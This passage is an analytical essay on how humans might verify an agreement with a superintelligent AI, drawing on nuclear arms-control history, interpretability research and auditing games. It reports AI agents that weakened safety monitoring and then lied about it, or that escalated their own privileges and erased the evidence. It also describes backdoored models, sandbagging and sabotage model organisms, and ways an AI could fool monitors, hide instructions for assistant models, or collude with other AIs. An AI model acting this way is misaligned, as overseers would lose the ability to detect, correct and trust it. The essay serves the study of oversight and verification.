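In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the method with patterns of small steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. The test showed whether two patterns matched without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, from the same year, describes another method that protects the warhead's design without relying on electronics or software.

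An AI can't hack an instrument that has no software, which makes such instruments appealing for checking on it. The bubble method is one example, but it works by matching an object to a template (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Humans could compare a server with one they had built themselves, but they have no trusted example of a superintelligence keeping its promises.

Designing the equipment jointly would also be riskier with a superintelligence than with other humans. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports the argument that both sides should develop a simple system together, so that they recognise it when it arrives. That makes sense between two groups of physicists, but humans working with a superintelligence might help build something that only the AI fully understood. It would be safer for humans to design the instruments alone and let the AI inspect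 them for hidden functions.

### The vault with the fooled camera

An AI might know that the sensors were wrong even if it had not tampered with them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how to get the AI to tell humans what it knows. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the vault's defences and chooses what to do by predicting what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may understand what happened, but the humans watching the video will still see a diamond.

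The humans could train a *reporter*, a part of the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", on cases where they know the answer. This might produce a reporter that honestly translates what the AI knows, or one that predicts what a human would conclude from the video. Both would give the same answers in every case the humans could label correctly. They would differ only when the camera had fooled the humans, who would then reward the reporter that predicted their mistaken conclusion.

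Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the honest reporter, and describe a situation in which each could fail:

- Humans could use AI assistants to label harder cases. But the reporter could learn to predict what humans with assistants would conclude, and some tampering might fool them too.
- Training could favour simpler reporters, since imitating a human's reasoning seems complicated. But if the AI thinks in very unfamiliar concepts, translating them might be even more complicated.
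- Training could favour faster reporters. But honest translation might also take more computing than imitation.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions for proposals, but found no solution that worked in every case.

Experiments have had some success with weaker models. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They could often still recover the right answer from the models' internal activity, though less reliably on questions harder than those used to develop the method. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. One effective way to uncover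 the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. *Liars' Bench* (2025) found that existing lie detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies.

In all of these experiments, the researchers could score each method because they knew the secret or the right answer. They would know neither if a superintelligence had fooled every sensor.

AI agents have already given false accounts of their conduct outside such experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, though it said the agent might only have been too persistent in its task. The company evidently did not rely on the agent's account alone, and humans checking an agreement would also need other evidence.

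### Tools supplied by the AI

The AI might offer humans better tools for checking it, such as a program that searches satellite images for hidden data centres. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that humans could not tell whether such tools worked.

One reply is that humans can test a tool on cases they already understand. They could give the program pictures of 300 data centres they know about, including some they have deliberately disguised. A tool that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests probably has an error rate below

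3/*n*,

with 95% confidence. After 300 correct answers, that is 1%.

This reply works for ordinary errors, but the bound covers only cases like the ones tested. The AI could write a program that finds every site humans know how to disguise but ignores any building with a particular pattern on its roof. If the pattern were a 64-bit code, a billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including it.

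Reading a program's source code might not reveal a back door. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how to hide one in a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a computer can run. The compiler inserts the back door into other programs and into new versions of itself, even though its own source code looks clean.

The source of a tool matters much less when humans can check each result. If one of the AI's tools reports a hidden data centre, inspectors can visit the site, but they would have to search everywhere to confirm a report that there are none. Humans could therefore use the AI's tools to find breaches, but should give little weight to those tools when they find nothing. A tool designed to mislead could still waste inspectors' time by sending them to the wrong places.

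Humans could also ask the AI for an explanation and build the tool themselves. It might teach them, for example, that a certain kind of cooling system leaves a distinctive heat pattern. They could confirm this at known sites and write their own program to look for the pattern. This seems much safer than running the AI's code, though the AI could still choose to teach them only methods that would miss its own sites.

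The supplement's argument is strongest for the kinds of help humans would most want, such as a device said to read the AI's intentions. Humans have no superintelligences with known intentions on which to test such a device.

### Weaker AI systems as assistants

Humans could use weaker AI systems to check the evidence. A weaker model is less capable of complicated deception, and people may have years of experience with it. It could compare every raw reading with the superintelligent AI's summaries, which would take human staff far too long.

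Redwood Research tried a version of this in 2023 with models that are long out of date. GPT-3.5 checked programs written by the stronger GPT-4, some of which contained deliberate back doors, and sent the most suspicious ones to humans. This worked substantially better than simpler precautions. But the two models were much closer in ability than a superintelligence and its monitor would be.

Using several assistants helps only if they have different weaknesses. If three assistants each catch 60% of falsified reports independently, together they will catch about 94%. But assistants trained on similar data, or on text written by the superintelligence, might well share the weaknesses it would prefer them to have.

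If the superintelligence had copies of the assistants, it could keep altering a false report until all of them accepted it. It might also hide instructions to the assistants in the data. Humans could keep some assistants secret and run them on isolated computers, but those assistants would still have to receive the data, along with any instructions hidden in it.

As with the AI's own tools, an alarm from an assistant would be more useful than an all-clear, because it gives inspectors something specific to examine, such as a missing hour of readings or a mismatch between two meters.

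## Reading the stronger party's code and values

Instruments and inspections can reveal what an AI has done, but whether it has broken the ban on preparing to overturn the agreement depends on what it intends. Humans could judge its intentions more directly if they could read its program and work out how it would act. In the best case, two parties who can read each other's programs can cooperate without a track record or the threat of punishment.

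### Programs that cooperate by proof

Game theorists study this with the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a version in which two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four. Informing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both inform, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Game theorists call staying silent *cooperating* and informing *defecting*.

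This can change if each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For example, both players could submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A player who switched to any other program would serve at least three years instead of two. But CliqueBot would defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

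*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some statement *P*, that if *P* is provable then *P* is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove *P* itself. The argument for FairBot goes as follows:

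1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
3. The formal system can confirm step 2 from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*.
4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

This version of FairBot may search forever. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that FairBots with a limited search also cooperate if the limit is large enough. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the size of that limit as an open problem.

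Even very short programs of this kind are hard to read. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) analyses CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough search limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. If a proof existed that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem again, the proof does exist. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-checked proof to settle the open problem of what happens when CUPOD meets a FairBot with a limited search.

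To cooperate this way, each party must have the other's complete program, be sure that this program will make the decision, and be able to prove how it will behave. Two superintelligences might manage this. Humans would have to prove facts about a mind far more complicated than CUPOD, and they have no source code for the AI to read. Their lack of source code matters because FairBot gives the other side a reason to cooperate only if that side can see that its own choice determines what FairBot does.

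AIs that can read each other might also cooperate against humans. Levine warns that humans could neither match nor detect such cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Humans who use several AIs to check one another might therefore want to stop them from reading each other's code.

### Is this the program that is running?

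An AI could disclose one program and run another. Humans can confirm that two files are identical by comparing their *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Confirming which program a computer is running is harder. One method, *remote attestation*, uses a security chip that computes a program's hash as the program loads and signs the result with a secret key. Humans who trust the chip then know which program started, but something could still alter the program in memory afterwards. An AI that extracted the key could also sign the hash of a program it wasn't running.

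Humans could also run the disclosed program on a random sample of recorded inputs and compare the results with the AI's recorded outputs. If another program had produced one output in 1,000, checking 3,000 would catch it with a probability of 95%. But a single output might be enough for a serious breach, and catching one in a billion with the same probability would take about 3 billion checks. The interactive proofs described earlier could cover every output without rerunning the work, though producing them would take the AI a lot of extra computing.

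None of these methods can show that the disclosed program is the only copy. An AI whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) took up 10 terabytes would fit on one hard drive. Humans would still have to search for other copies by tracking chips and electricity, however well they understood the disclosed one. A program that keeps learning also changes, so what humans read in January may be out of date by June. The agreement could require the AI to disclose each update before running it, but humans would then have to read the updates as fast as the AI produced them.

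### Deciding what a program will do

Even if humans have the right program, no method can determine for every program whether it would ever break the power cap. Given any program *Q*, someone could write a new program that runs *Q*, ignores its output, and orders 200 megawatts if *Q* ever stops. A method that could determine whether the new program breaks the cap could also determine whether *Q* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

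Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so in principle humans could check them all. But a single gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 states, which is far too many to check in practice.

Despite the theorem, humans can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written to be easy to check. Suppose every request the AI makes for electricity has to pass through a ten-line program that replaces any figure above 100 megawatts with 100. Humans can verify those ten lines without understanding the AI that makes the requests. They can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. This would exclude many harmless programs, and perhaps the superintelligence itself, but the AI, rather than humans, would have to produce the proofs.

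### Software with proofs

Engineers have already verified some important software this way. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code did exactly what a formal specification required. The verification took about 20 person-years. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the code correctly, though later work extended the proof to the compiled program. Engineers have since used seL4 in unmanned military helicopters.

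AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. The proofs establish fairly narrow properties. Those for one RISC-V chip library show that test programs built from it, running one thread at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program could satisfy this and still give wrong answers, or crash on a larger input.

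Machine-checked proofs are a good way to build the equipment around an AI. Humans could specify that a circuit breaker's software must cut the power within a second of the meter passing 105 megawatts, and let the AI write both the software and the proof. A proof checker would then confirm that the software met the specification, although the breaker could still be faulty. The same approach doesn't work for the AI's intentions, because nobody can write a specification for "does not prepare to overturn the agreement".

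### Triggers that nobody can find

Most of a modern AI's behaviour comes from its weights, which can hide things that the programmers' code does not reveal. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of interactive proofs, and three colleagues studied this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the contractor wants a secret way to get any application approved.

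In the paper's first construction, the contractor adds to the model a hidden check that approves any application whose small details encode a valid digital signature. Only someone with the contractor's secret key can produce such a signature, so the bank could test the model for years without triggering the backdoor. This hides the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model, but someone who reads the model's internals might notice the extra check.

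The second construction works even if the bank can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of learning that starts from a large set of random numbers. The contractor trains the model honestly on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

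These results assume that the bank cannot break the cryptography. The second result covers only certain classifiers, not today's large language models, and it requires the contractor to control the random numbers, so a bank that supplied its own could block this particular attack. But the results do show that complete access to a model's weights does not guarantee that a reader can find everything in them. The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 would not necessarily help humans find an AI's backdoor, since a weakness known only to the AI would be of no use to them.

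Humans may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, an idea Goldwasser and colleagues took up in *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025). Removal would be reasonable for a model that humans own and may retrain, but a superintelligence might not agree to let humans modify its mind to verify its promises.

### Turning activations into English

Today's models were not designed to be readable, and Levine writes that even the engineers who design them often cannot understand how they think, except by reading the text the models write while reasoning. Investigators relied on such text after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything.

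*Interpretability* researchers try to read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

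The descriptions can reveal things that a model does not write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had a model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the tool indicated that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to be about a mouse and used it to alter the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended in roughly half of their attempts, which is evidence that the description reflected a real plan.

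The tool has also helped in a more worrying case. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra access privileges and then removed the evidence. According to the tool's descriptions, the model was trying to avoid detection. An inspector would want this kind of evidence about a superintelligence.

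However, the descriptions are often partly false. One description for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by looking at the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Training also rewards reconstruction rather than usefulness to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training made the tool worse at some tasks, including naming the methods behind a model's answers to maths problems, even though its reconstructions improved. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate where the researchers could check them.

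### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers measure how well such tools work by running *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four human teams examined a model that tried to get high scores from its *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model first read invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

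Two later studies gave AI auditors the same task: *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* in 2025 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026. Others used different models:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI auditor had ten guesses for each model.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work with two harmless ones.
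- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mixed two models that hid their abilities during tests with three harmless ones.

| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, reward-model game | Weights and training data | All three found the aim |
| One human team, reward-model game | Questions only | Did not find the aim |
| AI auditor, same game, 2025 | Chat, interpretability tools and training-data search | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings |
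| AI auditor, same game, 2026 | Chat and English descriptions of activations | 12–15% |
| AI auditor, same game, 2026 | Chat and other interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| AI auditor, AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% |
| AI auditor, AuditBench | Chat and the best added tool | 58.0% |
| Human with an AI auditor, sabotage game | About 2,100 test conversations per audit | All five models classified correctly |
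| Human team, hidden-ability game | Questions and activations, 160 person-hours | One of five models classified correctly |
| Same team, hidden-ability game | Permission to train the models, 80 more person-hours | Two of five models classified correctly |

Access to training data greatly helped auditors in the reward-model game because they could search for the invented documents. A superintelligence might have developed its aims without any such documents. The 2026 results for that game are encouraging in this respect because the auditors had no training data, but they still failed at least 85% of the time.

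Concealment made the task much harder. Although Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, the AI auditor working alone flagged only one of the three. It missed the other two because it averaged thousands of conversations, which obscured the evidence that the human found by reading the most suspicious ones. The best tool in AuditBench generated varied openings for the model to continue and needed no access to the model's internals. It succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and most of the benefit disappeared when those models also had stronger concealment training.

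Taylor and colleagues' auditors also wrongly accused all three harmless models when they could not yet train the models. The opposing team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the deception detectors. Showing a model a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every model that had been hiding them, but it sometimes improved the harmless models as well. In an agreement with a superintelligence, mistakes like these could start a conflict over a breach that never happened.

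The result can also depend on how humans set up the audit. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), AI auditors built scenarios that might lead models to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and a separate panel of AI judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. Although the audited models stayed the same, one average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the model's past behaviour on a related test, and another fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when it received some sample code.

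### Could interpretability give high confidence?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. One good reason for optimism is that researchers can copy a model, replay the same moment thousands of times and change one activation to see what happens, which is impossible with a person. Another is that they can test their tools without knowing exactly what a model believes. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests more realistic, their tool generally found fewer signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

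Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though he considers it useful alongside other safeguards. One difficulty is that finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none.

A later experiment supports this caution. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI predictors whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The predictors did no better with any of three interpretability tools, including the one that writes descriptions in English, than they did by reading the conversation alone. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, so success at finding planted aims may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. This matters for an agreement because humans need to know what the AI would do in situations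 that have not happened yet.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger case when the AI being audited is a superintelligence. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of hidden behaviours. Even if such a tool never raised a false alarm, a verifier who was 50% confident that a model had no hidden behaviour would be only about 70% confident after a clean audit. A superintelligence would probably be harder to audit than the models in AuditBench. It might think in concepts that have no English equivalent, and it could learn which activations cause alarm.

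Like the AI-supplied tools discussed earlier, interpretability would be more useful for finding breaches than for ruling them out. If a description of the AI's internals mentioned a second data centre, inspectors could look for it.

### What a disclosed value leaves open

An AI could also tell humans what it values, but they would have to check this claim like any other. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the AI might be lying, deluding itself, or mistaken about what it will do later. Humans therefore could not rely on the claim even if they were sure the AI was sincere.

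Even an accurate statement of an AI's values would not be enough to predict its actions, because these also depend on its beliefs. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is harmless, but if its map marks a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

Values can also lead to surprising behaviour in new situations. When Karvonen and colleagues investigated why a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, they traced the behaviour to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Most people would approve of those values, but few would have predicted this result from reading them.

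The term on human opinion has the same difficulty. Suppose the AI truthfully says it values well-informed citizens. It might then covertly steer people away from a false belief to make them better informed. That would breach the agreement, even though the AI had not lied about its values.

Humans could make disclosed values more useful by asking the AI to predict how it would act in 1,000 described situations. Officials could then compare these predictions with its conduct as similar situations arose. Consistent matches would be good evidence about ordinary cases but, like any clean record, weak evidence about what the AI would do if it could safely overturn the agreement.

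A disclosure can also help humans decide where to look. If the AI admitted that it valued having as much computing power as possible, humans would have good reason to spend more of their inspection budget searching for undeclared data centres.

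## What a stronger party can do to be believed

A superintelligence that intends to keep its agreement is worse off if humans doubt it. They might cap its power use at 100 megawatts when they would allow a trusted AI 200, or punish it for a false alarm. States that keep their treaties likewise have an interest in showing that they do. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification from UNIDIR and VERTIC, lists demonstrating compliance among the purposes of inspection, but warns that a violator may use the same process to claim a false "clean bill of health". A sincere AI therefore needs to do something that an insincere one would not.

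### Signals that are too expensive to copy

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition in 1973, using the example of job applicants who study for a degree partly to show employers that they are able. An act separates sincere parties from insincere ones only if

cost to a sincere party < what it gains if others believe it, and

cost to an insincere party > what it gains if others believe it.

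Suppose the AI offers to publish a written record explaining its decisions. A sincere AI uses 1 unit of computing per page, while an insincere AI uses 7.5 because it has to invent a story that fits everything humans can check. Either AI gains 100 units if humans believe it. A 50-page record takes the sincere AI 50 units and the insincere one 375, so only the sincere AI publishes. Any length from 14 to 99 pages would have the same result.

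A more capable AI can invent a convincing story more cheaply, which narrows this range.

| Cost of faking one page | Insincere AI's gain if humans believe it | Lengths that separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 100 | 14 to 99 pages |
| 1.1 | 100 | 91 to 99 pages |
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 7.5 | 1,000 | None |

Once a false page takes no more effort to produce than an honest one, both the sincere and the insincere AI publish, and humans learn nothing from the record. The last row shows a separate problem. An insincere AI may gain much more from human trust than a sincere one, because trust could give it the chance to overturn the agreement. The record would have to run to 134 pages to deter it, and a sincere AI would not find a record that long worth publishing. A gesture that takes great effort can therefore come from the party with the most to gain by deception.

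Signals work better when an AI that plans to break the agreement expects to lose more by sending them than a sincere AI does. Suppose the AI gives humans a way to shut down its data centres, and a shutdown would lose it 1,000 units. If a sincere AI expects a 2% chance that humans will use it by mistake, its average loss from the offer is 20 units. An AI that plans a breach and expects a 60% chance of detection would lose 600 on average, so it would not make the offer if the breach gained it only 100. But if a more capable AI could cut the chance of detection to 5%, its average loss would fall to 50 and it would make the same offer as the sincere AI. If it could secretly disable the shutdown, it would lose almost nothing by making the offer.

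### What silence reveals

Humans can sometimes learn from what an AI declines to show them. Suppose its undeclared computing might draw anything from 0 to 100 megawatts, with every figure equally likely, and the AI can prove the true figure without effort or risk. If it stays silent, humans expect 50 megawatts on average. An AI using less than 50 would rather prove its figure, so humans infer from silence that the figure is between 50 and 100, or 75 on average. An AI using less than 75 then also prefers to disclose, and this repeats until humans take silence to mean 100. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in 1981, in work on sellers who know the quality of their goods.

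The reasoning weakens if proving the figure puts the AI at a disadvantage. If proving it hurts the AI as much as being suspected of having an extra 10 megawatts would, an AI with more than 80 megawatts stays silent. If it hurts as much as being suspected of an extra 50, every AI stays silent and humans learn nothing.

An AI also has less reason to disclose what it is hiding if humans are unsure whether it can prove the amount. If there is a 50% chance that it has no proof, an AI hiding more than about 59 megawatts can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has none. This seems the more serious problem for the agreement, because even a sincere AI may be unable to prove, in a way humans could check, that it owns no hidden data centre.

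An agreement can avoid some of the guesswork by making it a breach to withhold information. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union each listened to the other's broadcasts, known as *telemetry*, and could estimate how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, and the two sides then argued about which encryption did. START I largely settled the dispute in 1991. With limited exceptions, it banned encrypting or jamming the broadcasts, and it required each side to hand over recordings along with the information needed to interpret them. It also restricted storing the data in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting it.

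Telemetry was good evidence largely because the missile's own engineers relied on it, so a false broadcast would have misled them too unless they had another source. An AI could accept a similar rule, such as sending only readable messages between its data centres. It could still hide other messages inside the readable ones, as Simmons's work on signatures showed. The rule would therefore be most useful for messages whose readable content the AI needed for its own work.

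### Five things an AI could offer

An AI could permanently give up a capacity it would need to break an agreement. For example, it might dismantle its rockets and rocket factories so that it could not launch collectors to block the Sun. A sincere AI would lose the peaceful uses of spaceflight, but an insincere one would also lose this way of breaking the agreement, however clever it was. Humans would still not know whether it had hidden other factories or how quickly it could replace the ones it gave up. If it could build a new rocket factory in four months, dismantling the old ones would delay a breach by about four months. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that Iraq's weapons programmes ended after the Gulf War, but the people who knew how to restart them remained.

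The AI could also alter its own mind, either to remove a skill or to make its intentions readable. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers AIs that redesign themselves this way to win each other's trust, and points out that an AI could secretly change something in the outside world first. For example, it could start a second copy of itself and then delete its memory of doing so. Even a perfect inspection of its new mind might not reveal this. The redesign would also have to be drastic for humans to understand the resulting mind. Leskelä notes that researchers still mostly cannot explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

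The AI could also offer to act only through simple, slow systems. For example, it might send every instruction in plain language to human crews, who would wait a week before carrying it out. It would then be unable to act quickly, even in emergencies such as a spreading power failure. If one person can properly review 20 instructions a day, reviewing 10,000 a day would require 500 people. Those reviewers might understand every instruction and still not notice that together they would produce a data center, especially if one crew laid the cable, another installed the cooling and a third delivered the chips. They also couldn't be sure that the AI was acting only through the crews.

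An AI that invited unannounced inspections would give up some privacy and have its work interrupted. The invitation would give humans little assurance if the AI chose the sites, because it could leave out the one that mattered. Humans would need the right to inspect anywhere, including places where the AI said it had nothing, and they would have to keep using that right. The IAEA may in principle demand "special inspections", but Kelley (2023) argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it has in effect lost this power by hardly using it for about 50 years. Even frequent inspections would miss anything that inspectors did not recognise or that was somewhere they never went.

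Finally, the AI could accept limits before they restrict it. An AI that uses 10 megawatts loses little by agreeing to a cap of 100, so its agreement is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere AI would also agree and plan to break the cap later. But humans could install and test the meters, circuit breakers and chip registers while the AI was still too weak to interfere with them. A sincere AI would risk being stuck with a badly chosen cap, because humans would set it when they knew least. Humans would also have no proof that a much more capable version of the AI could not get around the equipment.

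### Openness that helps an attacker

A sincere AI might have good reason to refuse to make some of these offers. For example, humans could use a list of every data centre and its backup supply to check the power cap, but they could also use it to choose bombing targets.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might attack it or build up its own forces in response. The first can open itself to monitoring. A deal then has to meet two requirements:

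- *Transparency*: the chance of detecting a breach is high enough that breaching does not pay.
- *Security*: the monitoring does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

No deal can work if deterring a breach takes more openness than is safe. Suppose humans need an 80% chance of detecting undeclared computing, but any inspections that gave them more than a 60% chance would also show them how to destroy the AI. The AI would then refuse, whether or not it had anything to hide. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, even if a successful breach would be decisive.

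The paper's historical cases support its argument. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. The minister responsible for the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty instead gave American inspectors continuous access to one Soviet production site, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

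Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The figure includes all spending in those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it, but it shows that the cases were important.

An AI could try the same remedy by accepting narrow instruments that reveal only whether it has kept a term. If both sides trusted a third party, that party could also inspect the AI and report only the verdict. A superintelligence that humans had little hope of harming might face only a mild trade-off, and could be very open with little risk. Its openness would then be weak evidence of sincerity, because being open would be almost as safe for an insincere AI.

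### Two states that had to prove an absence

South Africa and Iraq each had to convince the world that they no longer had weapons programmes, and both were telling the truth.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them before joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its first declaration to the IAEA did not mention them. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that in September 1992 inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts of two enrichment plants. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. When inspectors included the uranium from the weapons, the total amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced.

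The weapons were harder to account for, because South Africa had destroyed most of the records along with them. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, concludes that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analyzed. South African officials helped by opening thousands of pages of documents about uranium production, according to South African History Online. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994. It did not report until about 2010, 19 years after the first declaration, that it had seen no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country, although South Africa granted the wider access needed for such a finding only in 2002.

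Iraq had far less time to convince UN inspectors, because the United States was already threatening to invade when they returned in November 2002. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had also deceived inspectors for years, and much of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. It claimed to have destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but no inspectors saw this happen and Iraq could not produce convincing evidence.

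Kelley reports that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March anyway. Their governments may have had other reasons to go to war, so it is hard to know whether better evidence would have stopped them.

Coe and Vaynman explain that Iraq had resisted earlier inspections because they threatened Saddam's own security. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that had both hidden the weapons programmes and protected him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. They were relying on the unravelling argument, which fails here because Saddam had a reason other than hiding weapons to keep inspectors out.

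Finding no direct evidence of weapons programmes did not help Iraq either, because American analysts believed it was so good at concealment that they would expect to find none even if the programmes continued. A superintelligence would start in the same position, since people would expect it to hide things well.

When South Africa had to show that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, it helped that other governments mostly trusted it, nobody was about to attack it, and inspectors could check whether its uranium accounts balanced. An AI could create similar advantages by letting humans watch whenever it destroyed equipment and by giving up things they could count, such as registered chips. Careful records would help less than they helped South Africa, because a superintelligence could forge them.

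### Written reasoning

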